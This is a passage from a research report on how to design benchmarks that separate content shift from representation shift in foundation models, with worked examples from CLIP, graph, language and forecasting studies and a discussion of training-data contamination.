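One of their comparisons shows how much a common format can contribute to a score. Their simplest method, which involved no pre-training on graphs, averaged the text representations of neighbouring nodes and chose the class whose name had the most similar representation. Without any labelled examples, it classified 67.4% of the papers in Cora correctly, compared with 30.4% for OFA and 18.3% for LLaGA, two graph foundation models pre-trained on other graphs. A good score on a new text-attributed graph is thus weak evidence that a model has learned anything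 transferable about graphs, because the score may come mostly from the text encoder.

The common format also didn't suit every graph equally well. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of seven molecular datasets, replacing the original atom features with text lowered the score on six of them. On one of these, MUV, the score fell from 70.7 to 64.9.

The benchmark can still show when one model can serve several fields whose data has been converted to text. Training OFA on all the molecular datasets together gave better results on all seven than training on the text version of each one separately. But training it on all the citation and shopping graphs together lowered average accuracy on citation graphs from 77.1% to 72.4%. These results don't show what would happen with graphs that have no text.

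*RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fine-tuning six pre-trained models on 12 molecular datasets. Besides splitting the molecules at random, it tested the models on molecules with new scaffolds (core structures) and on molecules of different sizes from those in training. These are content shifts too, although all the data is about molecules, and a model can cope with one better than the other. On a dataset about the enzyme BACE-1, a fully fine-tuned Mole-BERT had an AUROC of 80.1 with new scaffolds and 66.0 with new sizes. On a dataset about the blood-brain barrier, it did better with new sizes (87.4) than with new scaffolds (67.9). However, the test molecules differ between the splits, so some of these gaps may reflect how difficult those molecules are, as Calderon and colleagues warn.

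A chemist can learn from this benchmark which fine-tuning method to try first. For models pre-trained without labels, methods that keep the weights close to their pre-trained values, or mix the old and new weights, did best when fine-tuning labels were scarce. For models pre-trained with labels, methods that preserve the model's internal representations of the molecules did better. Liu and colleagues found similar rankings across different models of each type. This advice may not apply to social networks, because a method that works well in one domain can do poorly in another. Earlier work had found that training only a new output layer was robust for unfamiliar images, but it was consistently the worst method for molecular models pre-trained without labels.

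According to Yu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Graph Foundation Models* (Jinyu Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or edge, and pre-trains on a single dataset. This setup can test how well knowledge from one graph carries over to others of a similar format, but not whether pre-training on many different graphs would help, which is the main benefit expected of a graph foundation model.

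Combining one benchmark's results for new topics with another's results for new formats can give a full picture only if both benchmarks test the same models with the same procedure. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (2026) reports that the field has not settled on a common evaluation setting, so a difference between two benchmarks' results may come from the procedure.

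### When a single-axis test is enough

Single-axis tests also have advantages. By carefully controlling style, ImageNet-OOD, itself a single-axis test, exposed a weakness that looser tests had hidden. Such control is easier when only one thing has to change. It is especially valuable for graph foundation models, which, as *GSTBench* (2025) points out, tend to combine their own pre-training objectives, adaptation methods and architectures. Two such models therefore differ in many ways even when tested on the same data.

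Limited compute is another argument for varying one factor at a time. In *How to Benchmark Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation?*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) studied ten vision models on the task of assigning a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. They varied four technical settings, each with two options, and used four combinations of training and test data. With three runs per model, changing one thing at a time took eight configurations and 240 training runs. Testing every combination would have taken 64 configurations and 1,920 runs. A single run in the default configuration took about five hours on one high-end graphics processor, so they left the interactions between settings untested. Compute is less of an obstacle for a benchmark with only two subjects and two formats, which needs four combinations, and even less of one if the models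 are already trained.

A single-axis test can also be enough if deployment will change only one thing. The law office with typed files only needs to know how the two models do on typed legal notes, where Model A wins 90 to 72. Model A's performance on scans is irrelevant unless the office is wrong about its files or clients start sending photographs of their contracts, in which case the test no longer covers all the office's work.

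A test that varies only one factor may be enough to choose between models even when deployment changes more than one, provided that the second change affects all the models about equally. Kerssies and colleagues checked this for ten models. They trained each model once on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, and once on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then tested both versions on the real photographs. The two rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.73, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For ten models, this means that about six of the 45 pairs changed places.

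At least four of those six changes involved a single model. SAM, which Meta had trained to outline objects without naming them, fell from fifth place to ninth. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about what the objects were during pre-training, a weakness that did not matter much until the training images changed. The original ranking would have been a good guide for most people choosing a model, but not for someone interested in SAM. Kerssies and colleagues recommend including a domain shift in the benchmark whenever performance under such shifts matters.

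The rankings in the study by Noda and colleagues were also fairly stable when only the style changed. The study used a different measure, Spearman's rank correlation, which was 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, where 1 again means identical rankings. The rankings were much less stable when the subject and source of the images changed as well. NegPrompt was the best of the nine methods on ImageNet-X and the worst on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, while NegLabel went from eighth place to first.

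A stable ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Every model in the street-scene experiment was substantially less accurate when trained on the video game, and every method lost accuracy on ImageNet-FS-X. A hospital deciding whether to use any model at all needs the actual scores under its own conditions.

Two separate single-axis tests also cannot reveal an interaction between the shifts. The invented numbers for Models A and B contain no interaction, but to find out whether real models show one, researchers need a crossed design, which tests both shifts together.

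## How should training and test data be split to separate the two?

The most direct method is a crossed design, where researchers test one model on all four combinations of old or new content and old or new representation. How to interpret the four scores depends on the training data, because "new" can mean that the content or representation never appeared in training, or only that the two never appeared together.

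### From four scores to three effects

Let s(c, r) be a model's score on content c in representation r, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Suppose developers adapt a model to typed medical notes and keep some of those notes for testing. The score on the notes they kept is s(0,0). Typed legal notes give s(1,0), scanned medical notes s(0,1) and scanned legal notes s(1,1). Three quantities follow:

content effect = s(0,0) − s(1,0)

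representation effect = s(0,0) − s(0,1)

interaction = s(1,1) − s(1,0) − s(0,1) + s(0,0)

The two effects are losses, so a positive value means the shift lowered the score. The interaction is negative if the two shifts together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Accuracy (%), invented numbers | Typed | Scanned |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical notes** | 92 | 80 |
| **Legal notes** | 84 | 60 |

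Here the content effect is 8 points and the representation effect is 12, so if the two effects simply added, the model would score 72% on scanned legal notes. It scores 60%, so the interaction is 60 − 84 − 80 + 92 = −12 points. Perfect character recognition would add 12 points on medical notes but 24 on legal ones, so testing only on medical notes would underestimate the benefit for a law office with a paper archive.

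Predicting the joint score by a rule other than adding up the losses can reverse the sign of the interaction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a pre-trained model that controls a simulated robot arm, under several changes to its setup, alone and in pairs. Moving the camera alters only the recording of the scene, while moving the arm's starting position alters the scene itself, so the two changes resemble a representation shift and a content shift, respectively. The model completed 97.1% of tasks without any change, 57.3% with the camera moved, 39.1% with the arm moved and 19.05% with both.

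Adding the effects of the two changes gives a predicted success rate of −0.7% for the pair, which is impossible. The actual rate is 19.75 points higher, so the interaction is positive and the changes appear to partly cancel out. Multiplying the effects makes the changes appear to compound instead. The camera change preserves 59% of the successes and the arm change 40%, which gives a predicted joint rate of 23.1%, about four points above the actual one. Fei and colleagues use a measure whose sign follows the multiplication rule, and conclude that combined changes add difficulty beyond their separate effects.

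Neither rule is wrong, but addition is a poor guide when the losses are large enough to push scores towards zero. A benchmark should state its rule and publish all four scores so that readers can apply another. In the notes example the choice hardly matters, since multiplication predicts 73%, far above 60%. It doesn't matter at all for a reversal like the one in the Arabic translation study, where the easiest topic in the news was the hardest in the comments, because no change of scale that keeps scores in order could remove the reversal.

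### When one test is harder than another

The formulas don't account for the possibility that legal notes are harder for any model. Calderon and colleagues' target drop corrects for this in a single shift, and it extends to all four cells. Researchers train a reference model on each kind of note and calculate how far the original model's performance falls below the reference model's.

| Accuracy (%), invented numbers | Original model | Reference model | Shortfall |
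|---|---|---|---|
| Typed medical notes | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Typed legal notes | 84 | 86 | 2 |
| Scanned medical notes | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Scanned legal notes | 60 | 74 | 14 |

Only 2 of the 8 points lost on typed legal notes are now attributed to the model, compared with 10 of the 12 lost on scanned medical notes. These separate shortfalls add up to 12 points and the joint shortfall is 14, so the interaction falls from 12 points to 2. The other 10 points came from the notes, perhaps because court stamps covered some of the text.

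The correction often matters for real models too. Calderon and colleagues studied seven language tasks. In five of them, a fine-tuned model's score on a new domain had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 with the score of a model trained on that domain, but at most 0.31 with its own score on the old domain.

The correction is incomplete for foundation models. Few researchers can repeat the pre-training, so they usually build the reference by adapting the same pre-trained model to the new data. If pre-training included no scans, both models are weaker on scans, and the shortfall understates the representation effect. The reference also needs labelled data from every cell, which a team facing a new setting may not have. If a benchmark has this data, it can use each domain as both the old one and the new one in turn. Differences in difficulty between domains then cancel out in the average drop,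 but they can still distort the result for any single pair.

### Holding out a class, a style or a combination

The next decision is what to leave out of training. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, plus sketches of cats, can recognize sketches of dogs. This is one of four ways to choose the training data so that the same test images are new to the model.

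| Held out of training | Training images | What a sketch of a dog then requires |
|---|---|---|
| The style | Photographs of cats and dogs | A known animal in a new style |
| The class | Photographs and sketches of cats | A new animal in a known style |
| Both | Photographs of cats | A new animal in a new style |
| Only the combination | Photographs of cats and dogs, sketches of cats | A known animal in a known style, paired for the first time |

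Holding out a style from training creates a representation shift, and holding out a class creates a content shift. Holding out only a combination, such as sketches of dogs, creates neither, because the training data still includes other sketches and other images of dogs. Success on such a test is called compositional generalization. Using this test for the s(1,1) cell would probably overestimate how well the model performs when both the class and the style are unfamiliar.

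The usual terms do not clearly distinguish a held-out style from a held-out combination. In *OODBench* (2026), for example, both would count as covariate shifts because their labels are familiar.

Much current work on image models doesn't cross the two factors. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (November 2026) and *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) evaluate ways of adapting models such as CLIP during use, and both use the same two collections of tests. One consists of ImageNet and four variants with ImageNet's classes, including a set of sketches. The other has ten datasets with different classes, such as aircraft, flowers and pets. Neither collection includes matching sketches of the aircraft or flowers, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two factors. One of the ten datasets, EuroSAT, consists of satellite pictures, so it changes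 the type of image along with the classes. Yu and colleagues' graph benchmark, by contrast, has four settings that vary topic and format.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had built controlled splits for image classifiers years earlier in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They described each image by a label, such as its shape, and a second attribute that the model should ignore, such as its colour. From the same data, they made training sets in which certain shapes mostly came in certain colours, some colours were rare, or some colours were missing. The test set contained every combination equally often. This let them study the three problems separately, but they never held out a label, so their design doesn't include content shift in the sense of a new class.

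Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, and no method was best on all of them. Pre-training on ImageNet often helped, but not on tissue slides from different hospitals. The results also depended on which attribute was the label. On one set of simple drawings, every method was perfectly accurate on unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not on unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. A score for robustness to an unseen attribute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

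The number of combinations a benchmark holds out also matters. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) arranges two attributes with n values each in an n × n grid and trains models on k combinations for each value. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, a model trains on eight combinations, which include every colour and every shape twice, and is tested on the other eight. For models trained from scratch, accuracy on the unseen combinations improved with more training combinations but not with more images of the same ones.

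They also prove that two combinations per value can be enough for perfect generalization if the model represents a red square as the sum of one vector for red and another for square. Pre-trained models seem to do this only partly. When Uselis and colleagues froze CLIP and other vision models and trained small classifiers on top of them, the classifiers did better than chance on unseen combinations but made errors. A benchmark should report k, the number of combinations per value, because a model that fails with two might succeed with three.

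Such an experiment controls the small classifier's training data, but CLIP's pre-training data may have included the missing combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, therefore searched the pre-training data. They selected test pictures whose objects had each appeared in that data, but never all together. CLIP models found the picture that matched a caption about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones, and did better when the individual objects were common in the pre-training data.

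This is encouraging evidence that CLIP can recombine what it knows, but it concerns combinations of objects, so it covers only content paired with other content. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for pairs such as texture and shape. They did not test whether CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar style, because their software could not label style reliably.

### What has to stay constant

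To be reliable, a comparison between splits should hold constant the training set size, class balance, test set, tuning effort and strength of the shift.

Training sets should be similar in size, because adding sketches to a set of photographs gives the model more images as well as a new style. Kempf and colleagues removed images from their training mixtures to keep the totals comparable, while preserving the proportions of styles and classes as far as they could. They also added photographs of every test class to the basic training set, so that a class would not be hard merely because it was rare. They averaged accuracy over classes so that classes with many test images would not dominate the result.

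Using one test set for every training condition keeps difficulty constant. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, show how much such a comparison can reveal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, to tell which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. In this task style is the label and content is the distraction. They varied how far the translations overlapped in content, which they define as

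α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the passage and S the translation. At α = 0, each translation supplies different passages, so the passage alone reveals the answer. At α = 1, all of them supply the same passages, and only the wording helps.

With two translations, a model trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data that also had no overlap, but only 55.3% at α = 1, where guessing would give 50%. It had relied on what the passages were about rather than on their style. A model trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on the same fully overlapping test. If each model had been tested only on data that matched its training data, the first would have ranked higher even though it was worse at distinguishing style.

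Liu and colleagues warn that scores at different values of α are not directly comparable, because some test sets may be harder. They therefore compare shifts in opposite directions. The model trained at α = 1 and tested at α = 0 scored 87.4%, while the model trained at α = 0 and tested at α = 1 scored 55.3%. These scores still come from two test sets, so a difference in difficulty could affect the 32.1-point gap. Comparing both models at α = 1 avoids this problem and gives almost the same gap, 31.4 points.

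Unequal tuning can also create a false difference between models. Wiles and colleagues searched over training settings for each method, ran each setting with five random seeds and normally chose the best one using validation data from the training distribution. Uselis and colleagues instead chose the best version of each model by its score on the test combinations. This suited their question of whether models can recombine attributes under favourable conditions, but it makes the scores too optimistic for predicting performance in use. A benchmark should choose settings without using the test combinations.

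The strength of the shift needs the same care, since "scanned" covers both a clean page and an illegible one. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten increasing levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits and trained small networks on clean and barely noisy ones. At level 4, the best networks trained with a method called CAD averaged 94.1%, compared with 93.2% for another method, Mixup. One level higher, the order reversed, and the same networks scored 78.7% and 84.1%. Li and colleagues also found that pre-training did not remove this sensitivity, since even a mild shift could sharply lower the accuracy of adapted CLIP models if it was of a kind rarely seen in pre-training. A benchmark with one level of noise can therefore measure robustness only to that level.

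### Training CLIP with and without sketches

Kempf and colleagues used most of these controls in their experiments, training CLIP models from scratch so that they could choose the training data for each one. Besides photographs, their images came in five styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (rough doodles). They chose 15 test classes, including axes, bananas, lions and saxophones, at random from different categories, rejecting some candidates that were too similar. The other 330 classes could appear in training in any style.

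Each test style had four training conditions. The first used almost only photographs, and the second added every style except the test style. The other two included the test style, but only for the 330 classes not used in testing. One of these combined it with photographs alone, and the other with photographs and all the other styles. Every model classified the same images of the 15 test classes in the test style, choosing among all 345 class names. All four conditions included photographs of the test classes, so the experiment tests generalization to new styles and new combinations of class and style, not to new content.

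Kempf and colleagues also trained models on the test classes in the test style to find out how much accuracy was achievable. This upper bound serves the same purpose as a reference model trained on the target.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) | Accuracy on clipart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Photographs and other styles, test style held out | 30.1 | 27.4 |
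| Photographs and the test style for 330 classes | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| Photographs, other styles and the test style for 330 classes | 28.1 | 27.6 |
| As in the row above, plus the test classes in the test style (upper bound) | 44.3 | 36.6 |

Training on other styles as well as photographs raised accuracy by 10.6 points on sketches and 7.1 on clipart, even though the models had still not trained on the test style. It did not help on paintings, where accuracy was 34.1% with photographs alone and 33.8% with other styles added.

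Surprisingly, training on sketches of 330 classes did not help with sketches of the other 15. With other styles in the training set, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% for models trained without any sketches from the collection. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalizing to a new combination can be harder than generalizing to an entirely new style.

The evidence that partial exposure does harm is mixed. The two-point gap on sketches is small, given standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4 across three training runs, and clipart shows no such gap. The study repeats the comparison with other encoders, training data and loss functions. Across the six set-ups and two styles, partial exposure gave the higher score in seven of 12 cases when training included other styles, but the lower score in ten of 12 when it did not. Partial exposure therefore seems to do harm mainly when the model has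 few other styles to learn from.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model trained on sketches of only 330 classes may learn that a sketch always shows one of them. That rule works throughout training but misleads the model at test time, when every sketch shows one of the other 15 classes. When they replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes outside the 345 possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, or from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles. Exposure to sketches now clearly helped, since models trained without them reached only 30.1%.

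The replacement sketches came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so they might have helped for some other reason, such as a better range of subjects. A further experiment makes it less likely that this fully explains the improvement. Kempf and colleagues kept the ImageNet sketches in training and gradually removed the original classes. Accuracy rose as the overlap with the possible answers shrank, with two exceptions. Ordinary image classifiers showed the same pattern, improving from 22.2% to 30.1% with the replacement sketches.

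For a benchmark builder, this means the list of possible answers is part of the split. If the list mixes classes the model has seen in the test style with classes it has not, a low score may reflect a bias towards the seen classes rather than an inability to read the style. Reporting accuracy a second time, with only the unseen classes as options, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Quickdraw shows a different kind of failure. Models trained on all the other styles and on doodles of the 330 classes recognized 50.7% of the doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of the doodles from the 15 test classes, a failure that an average over all five styles would have hidden. Removing the style name from the captions did not help. Kempf and colleagues found that, inside the networks, doodles shared fewer features with the other styles than those styles shared with one another. The models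 had apparently learned to recognize doodles separately, so training on photographs of lions did little to help them recognize a doodle of a lion.

Fixing the test set and changing the training data gives cleaner comparisons than testing one finished model on four kinds of data, but it takes much more compute. The experiments took about 25,000 GPU hours, for models far smaller than those in wide use. Larger training sets are also harder to control. Kempf and colleagues used CC12M, a collection of millions of captioned web images, as a base that was meant to be photographic. Accuracy on sketches was already 48.3% before they added any other style, and they note that CC12M contains many sketches.

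## Can anything still count as unseen for a model trained on the web?

A benchmark's author can decide what a model sees during adaptation, but usually not what it saw in pre-training. Another team assembled the pre-training data, often by copying much of the public web, and may never have published it. A held-out style may therefore be familiar to the model, as sketches were to the models that Kempf and colleagues trained on CC12M. Material can still count as unseen if researchers know the training data well enough to show it was absent, or if the material is too new or too strange to have been included.

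### Copies of test items and more of the same style

Training data can contain copies or near-copies of test items (sample contamination) or other content in the same style or format (domain contamination). Deleting the copies does not remove the domain contamination. For example, if a test includes a sketch of a lion, deleting every copy of that sketch from the training data could still leave a million sketches of other things.

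In 2023, researchers took LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and removed those that closely resembled standard test images. CLIP models trained on the rest still did well on sketches and artworks, which seemed to show that they could generalize to new styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included several of the same people, found that the filtered collection still contained many such images. Drawings, paintings and other renditions made up at least 6.4% of it, compared with at least 7.9% before the removal.

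### Training CLIP without drawings

To find out how much those renditions mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without them. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION containing about 200 million images. One annotator labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions, but a grainy photograph still counted as natural if its fine texture survived.

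The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images. On a validation set, they required 98% of the images accepted as natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions, to be classified correctly. At this strict setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set. In the whole collection, they identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out almost two thirds of the images as ambiguous.

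At the same strict setting, renditions made up only 0.4% of the training images in ImageNet, the curated collection used to train earlier vision models. Sketches were therefore close to a new style for those models, but not for models trained on the web. The test sets also mixed styles. In a test set of infographics, 134 of 1,000 hand-labelled images were natural, so the team also made cleaned versions of the tests.

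They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equal numbers of images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

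The model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web images, scoring 21.8 points lower. It did slightly better on natural images. On most of the rendition tests, its score was about 0.4 times the other model's, and this ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On the original, uncleaned tests, the average gap was smaller, at 18.7 points, probably because some of the supposed renditions were natural images.

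In mixing experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that adding renditions to a fixed set of natural images raised accuracy on renditions much faster than adding more natural images did. Natural images still helped, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. With the total dataset size fixed, a fairly balanced mixture gave the best overall results. The paper's text gives the best range as one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

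The tests have between 200 and 991 classes, so the model's 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and it must have carried something over from photographs to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains is therefore too strong. They also acknowledge that CLIP generalizes slightly.

A more serious problem is that the team did not control which objects appeared in each training set. Some things appear online mostly as drawings, so removing renditions may have removed objects as well as a style. This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because accuracy on photographs of the tested objects did not fall, as it should have if the natural set had lacked them.

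### Does it matter how a model became robust?

A company that wants to sort drawings has little reason to care whether its model learned from other drawings. Exposure is a legitimate source of robustness for this purpose, and the mixing experiments suggest how to get more of it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) consider a similar objection to their own work on language models, which is that developers may no longer aim for models that generalize beyond their training data and may instead try to include all common tasks in it. The usefulness of current models suggests that this can work. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers should then say so openly, and that interpolating between familiar examples may not be equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar ones.

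The objection succeeds for users whose data resembles the web. It does not help a hospital that records its notes on a form it designed itself and never put online. A high score on sketches says little about how a model will cope with that form if the score came from training on millions of sketches. Both sides can be right, because they are asking about different things:

| Measurement | Question it answers |
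|---|---|
| A web-trained model's score on drawings | How well will this model handle drawings like those online? |
| The score of a similar model trained without drawings | How well does this way of training carry over to a missing style? |
| The difference between the two, at equal training size | How much of the first score depends on exposure? |
| A web-trained model's score on a newly invented distortion | How well does this model handle something it has probably never met? |

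A benchmark that reports only the first of these measures robustness that a customer can use, but it does not show extrapolation, meaning success on a kind of data absent from training. The remedies for contamination differ in which of the other questions they let researchers answer, and in who can afford them.

### Training from scratch on filtered data

Leaving the material out of training gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a lot of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used roughly 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train about 28 models, which were small by current standards.

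A recent example for text is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so a programming test is about as new to a model like talkie as a test can be. In one experiment, Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and modern models a few example Python programs, then allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. The old-text models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

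Even a 1930 cutoff did not exclude all later information. The anachronism filter missed some documents, and talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Talkie's training data also differs from its twin's in encoding as well as content, because the old texts had to be transcribed from paper. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's disadvantage may therefore come from garbled characters rather than the 1930 cutoff.

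Making a trained model forget some of its data takes less compute than training a new model without that data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with CLIP and DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other styles. CLIP was trained until a classifier had trouble distinguishing its internal representations of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while ordinary training continued on other images to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the ordinary training alone. But accuracy also fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet photographs, and from 49.7% to 45.5% on average across 33 other datasets. The procedure damaged more than knowledge of particular styles, so the result only approximates a model that never saw them.

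### Creating new formats and new content

Researchers can change the test instead of the model. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this for image distortions. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar defects to photographs. These were new to models trained on ImageNet, but blurry and noisy pictures are common on the web. LAION-C uses six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

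Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models trained on the web. They easily found images like those of ImageNet-C by searching LAION, models scored lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and a standard measure of the distance between image collections was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This evidence doesn't prove that the distortions are absent from web data, because a test can be hard without being new and photographic mosaics do exist online. It supports the weaker claim that they are much rarer there than ImageNet-C's distortions.

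To check that the distorted images still contained the answer, the team also fine-tuned one model on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs covered with stickers. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the model rather than to lost information.

The results are also evidence that exposure does not explain all robustness. Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. If the distortions are rare online, web-trained models have learned something that extends beyond familiar defects. This is compatible with CLIP's lower accuracy on drawings, because LAION-C starts from ordinary photographs, which still contain many familiar cues after distortion.

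Testing a model on events that happened after its release does not guarantee that the content is new to it, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. They tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pre-trained models, on data such as weather, electricity use and visits to Wikipedia pages. All the test data dated from 2026, after the release of every model, so sample contamination was impossible.

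The pre-trained models won in five of the seven groups of data. Their largest advantage was on weekly Wikipedia visits, where the best of them had 28% less error than the best classical method. But Wikipedia visits up to late 2023 made up most of the training data for TimesFM, a Google model. The TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places above them on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the series' difficulty cannot explain the difference.

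Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the effect modest, and they treat it as an association because TimesFM could suit Wikipedia traffic for some other reason. But their argument about dates does not depend on the size of the effect. A model cannot have memorized data from after its training, but it may still be familiar with that kind of data. A benchmark meant to test new domains has to hold out domains, which requires knowing what the models trained on.

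### Searching open training data

Some developers publish their training data, so others can search it for test material. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for what they call soft contamination, meaning training items that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. In this report's terms, such a test item has old content in a new representation, so soft contamination is roughly the opposite of domain contamination.

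The researchers searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pre-training data. A program compared the meaning of each test item with that of the training items, and a language model judged the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate in meaning for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters look mostly for shared strings of text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and an even smaller share of the MBPP duplicates.

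Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to at least 86%. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but the model was close to guessing there, so the test might have missed a real gain. When duplicates appeared at the rate they estimated for real training data (four per test item in every 10,000 examples), three models still gained 10 to 11 points on the other half of MuSR. Training on material that only resembled MuSR barely changed the score.

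Holding out half of a benchmark therefore does not make that half unseen in any useful sense, because both halves were constructed the same way. However, the gains sometimes extended beyond the benchmark used for training. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised accuracy on a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

### Reporting exposure as a variable

If researchers can't remove the exposure, a benchmark can report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar material. This is simplest when they do the pre-training themselves, as with the seen and unseen datasets in graph benchmarks. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of scoring how familiar each test image is to CLIP. One is the image's similarity to the nearest image in LAION, and the other is how closely CLIP matches the image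 with the name of its correct class before any fine-tuning.

An image's similarity to a training image only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, but how well it matched its class name was a good predictor. Accuracy was near zero for the worst-matched images and near 100% for the best-matched. Teterwak and colleagues therefore used a threshold on this match score to split five standard datasets into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" images. Every fine-tuning method they tested did poorly on the out-of-pretraining images, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones.

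The split is useful for judging fine-tuning methods because it shows whether they add anything to what the model could already do. However, the labels for its groups are stronger than the evidence justifies. A low score shows that CLIP had not learned to connect the image with its class, which could be because that kind of image was missing from pre-training, or because the image is mislabelled or just difficult.

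Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored 33 datasets by their distance from it. A score that combined the unfamiliarity of the images and the class names had a correlation of −0.756 with performance. The image score alone had almost none (−0.099), so a benchmark that ranked datasets only by their images would have missed most of the pattern. But distance from ImageNet only measures how new a dataset is relative to the fine-tuning data, not whether CLIP saw similar data in pre-training.

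### What outsiders can do with closed models

The developers of the best-known commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders have to infer exposure from the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one method. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in public software. OpenAI had one model test three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, varying its prompts to elicit anything they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

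A model's ability to recall a sample is strong evidence of contamination, but failure to recall it proves little, since a model may have learned from a document it cannot recite. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later noted that scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models, more exposure to the benchmark or both could explain the rise, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

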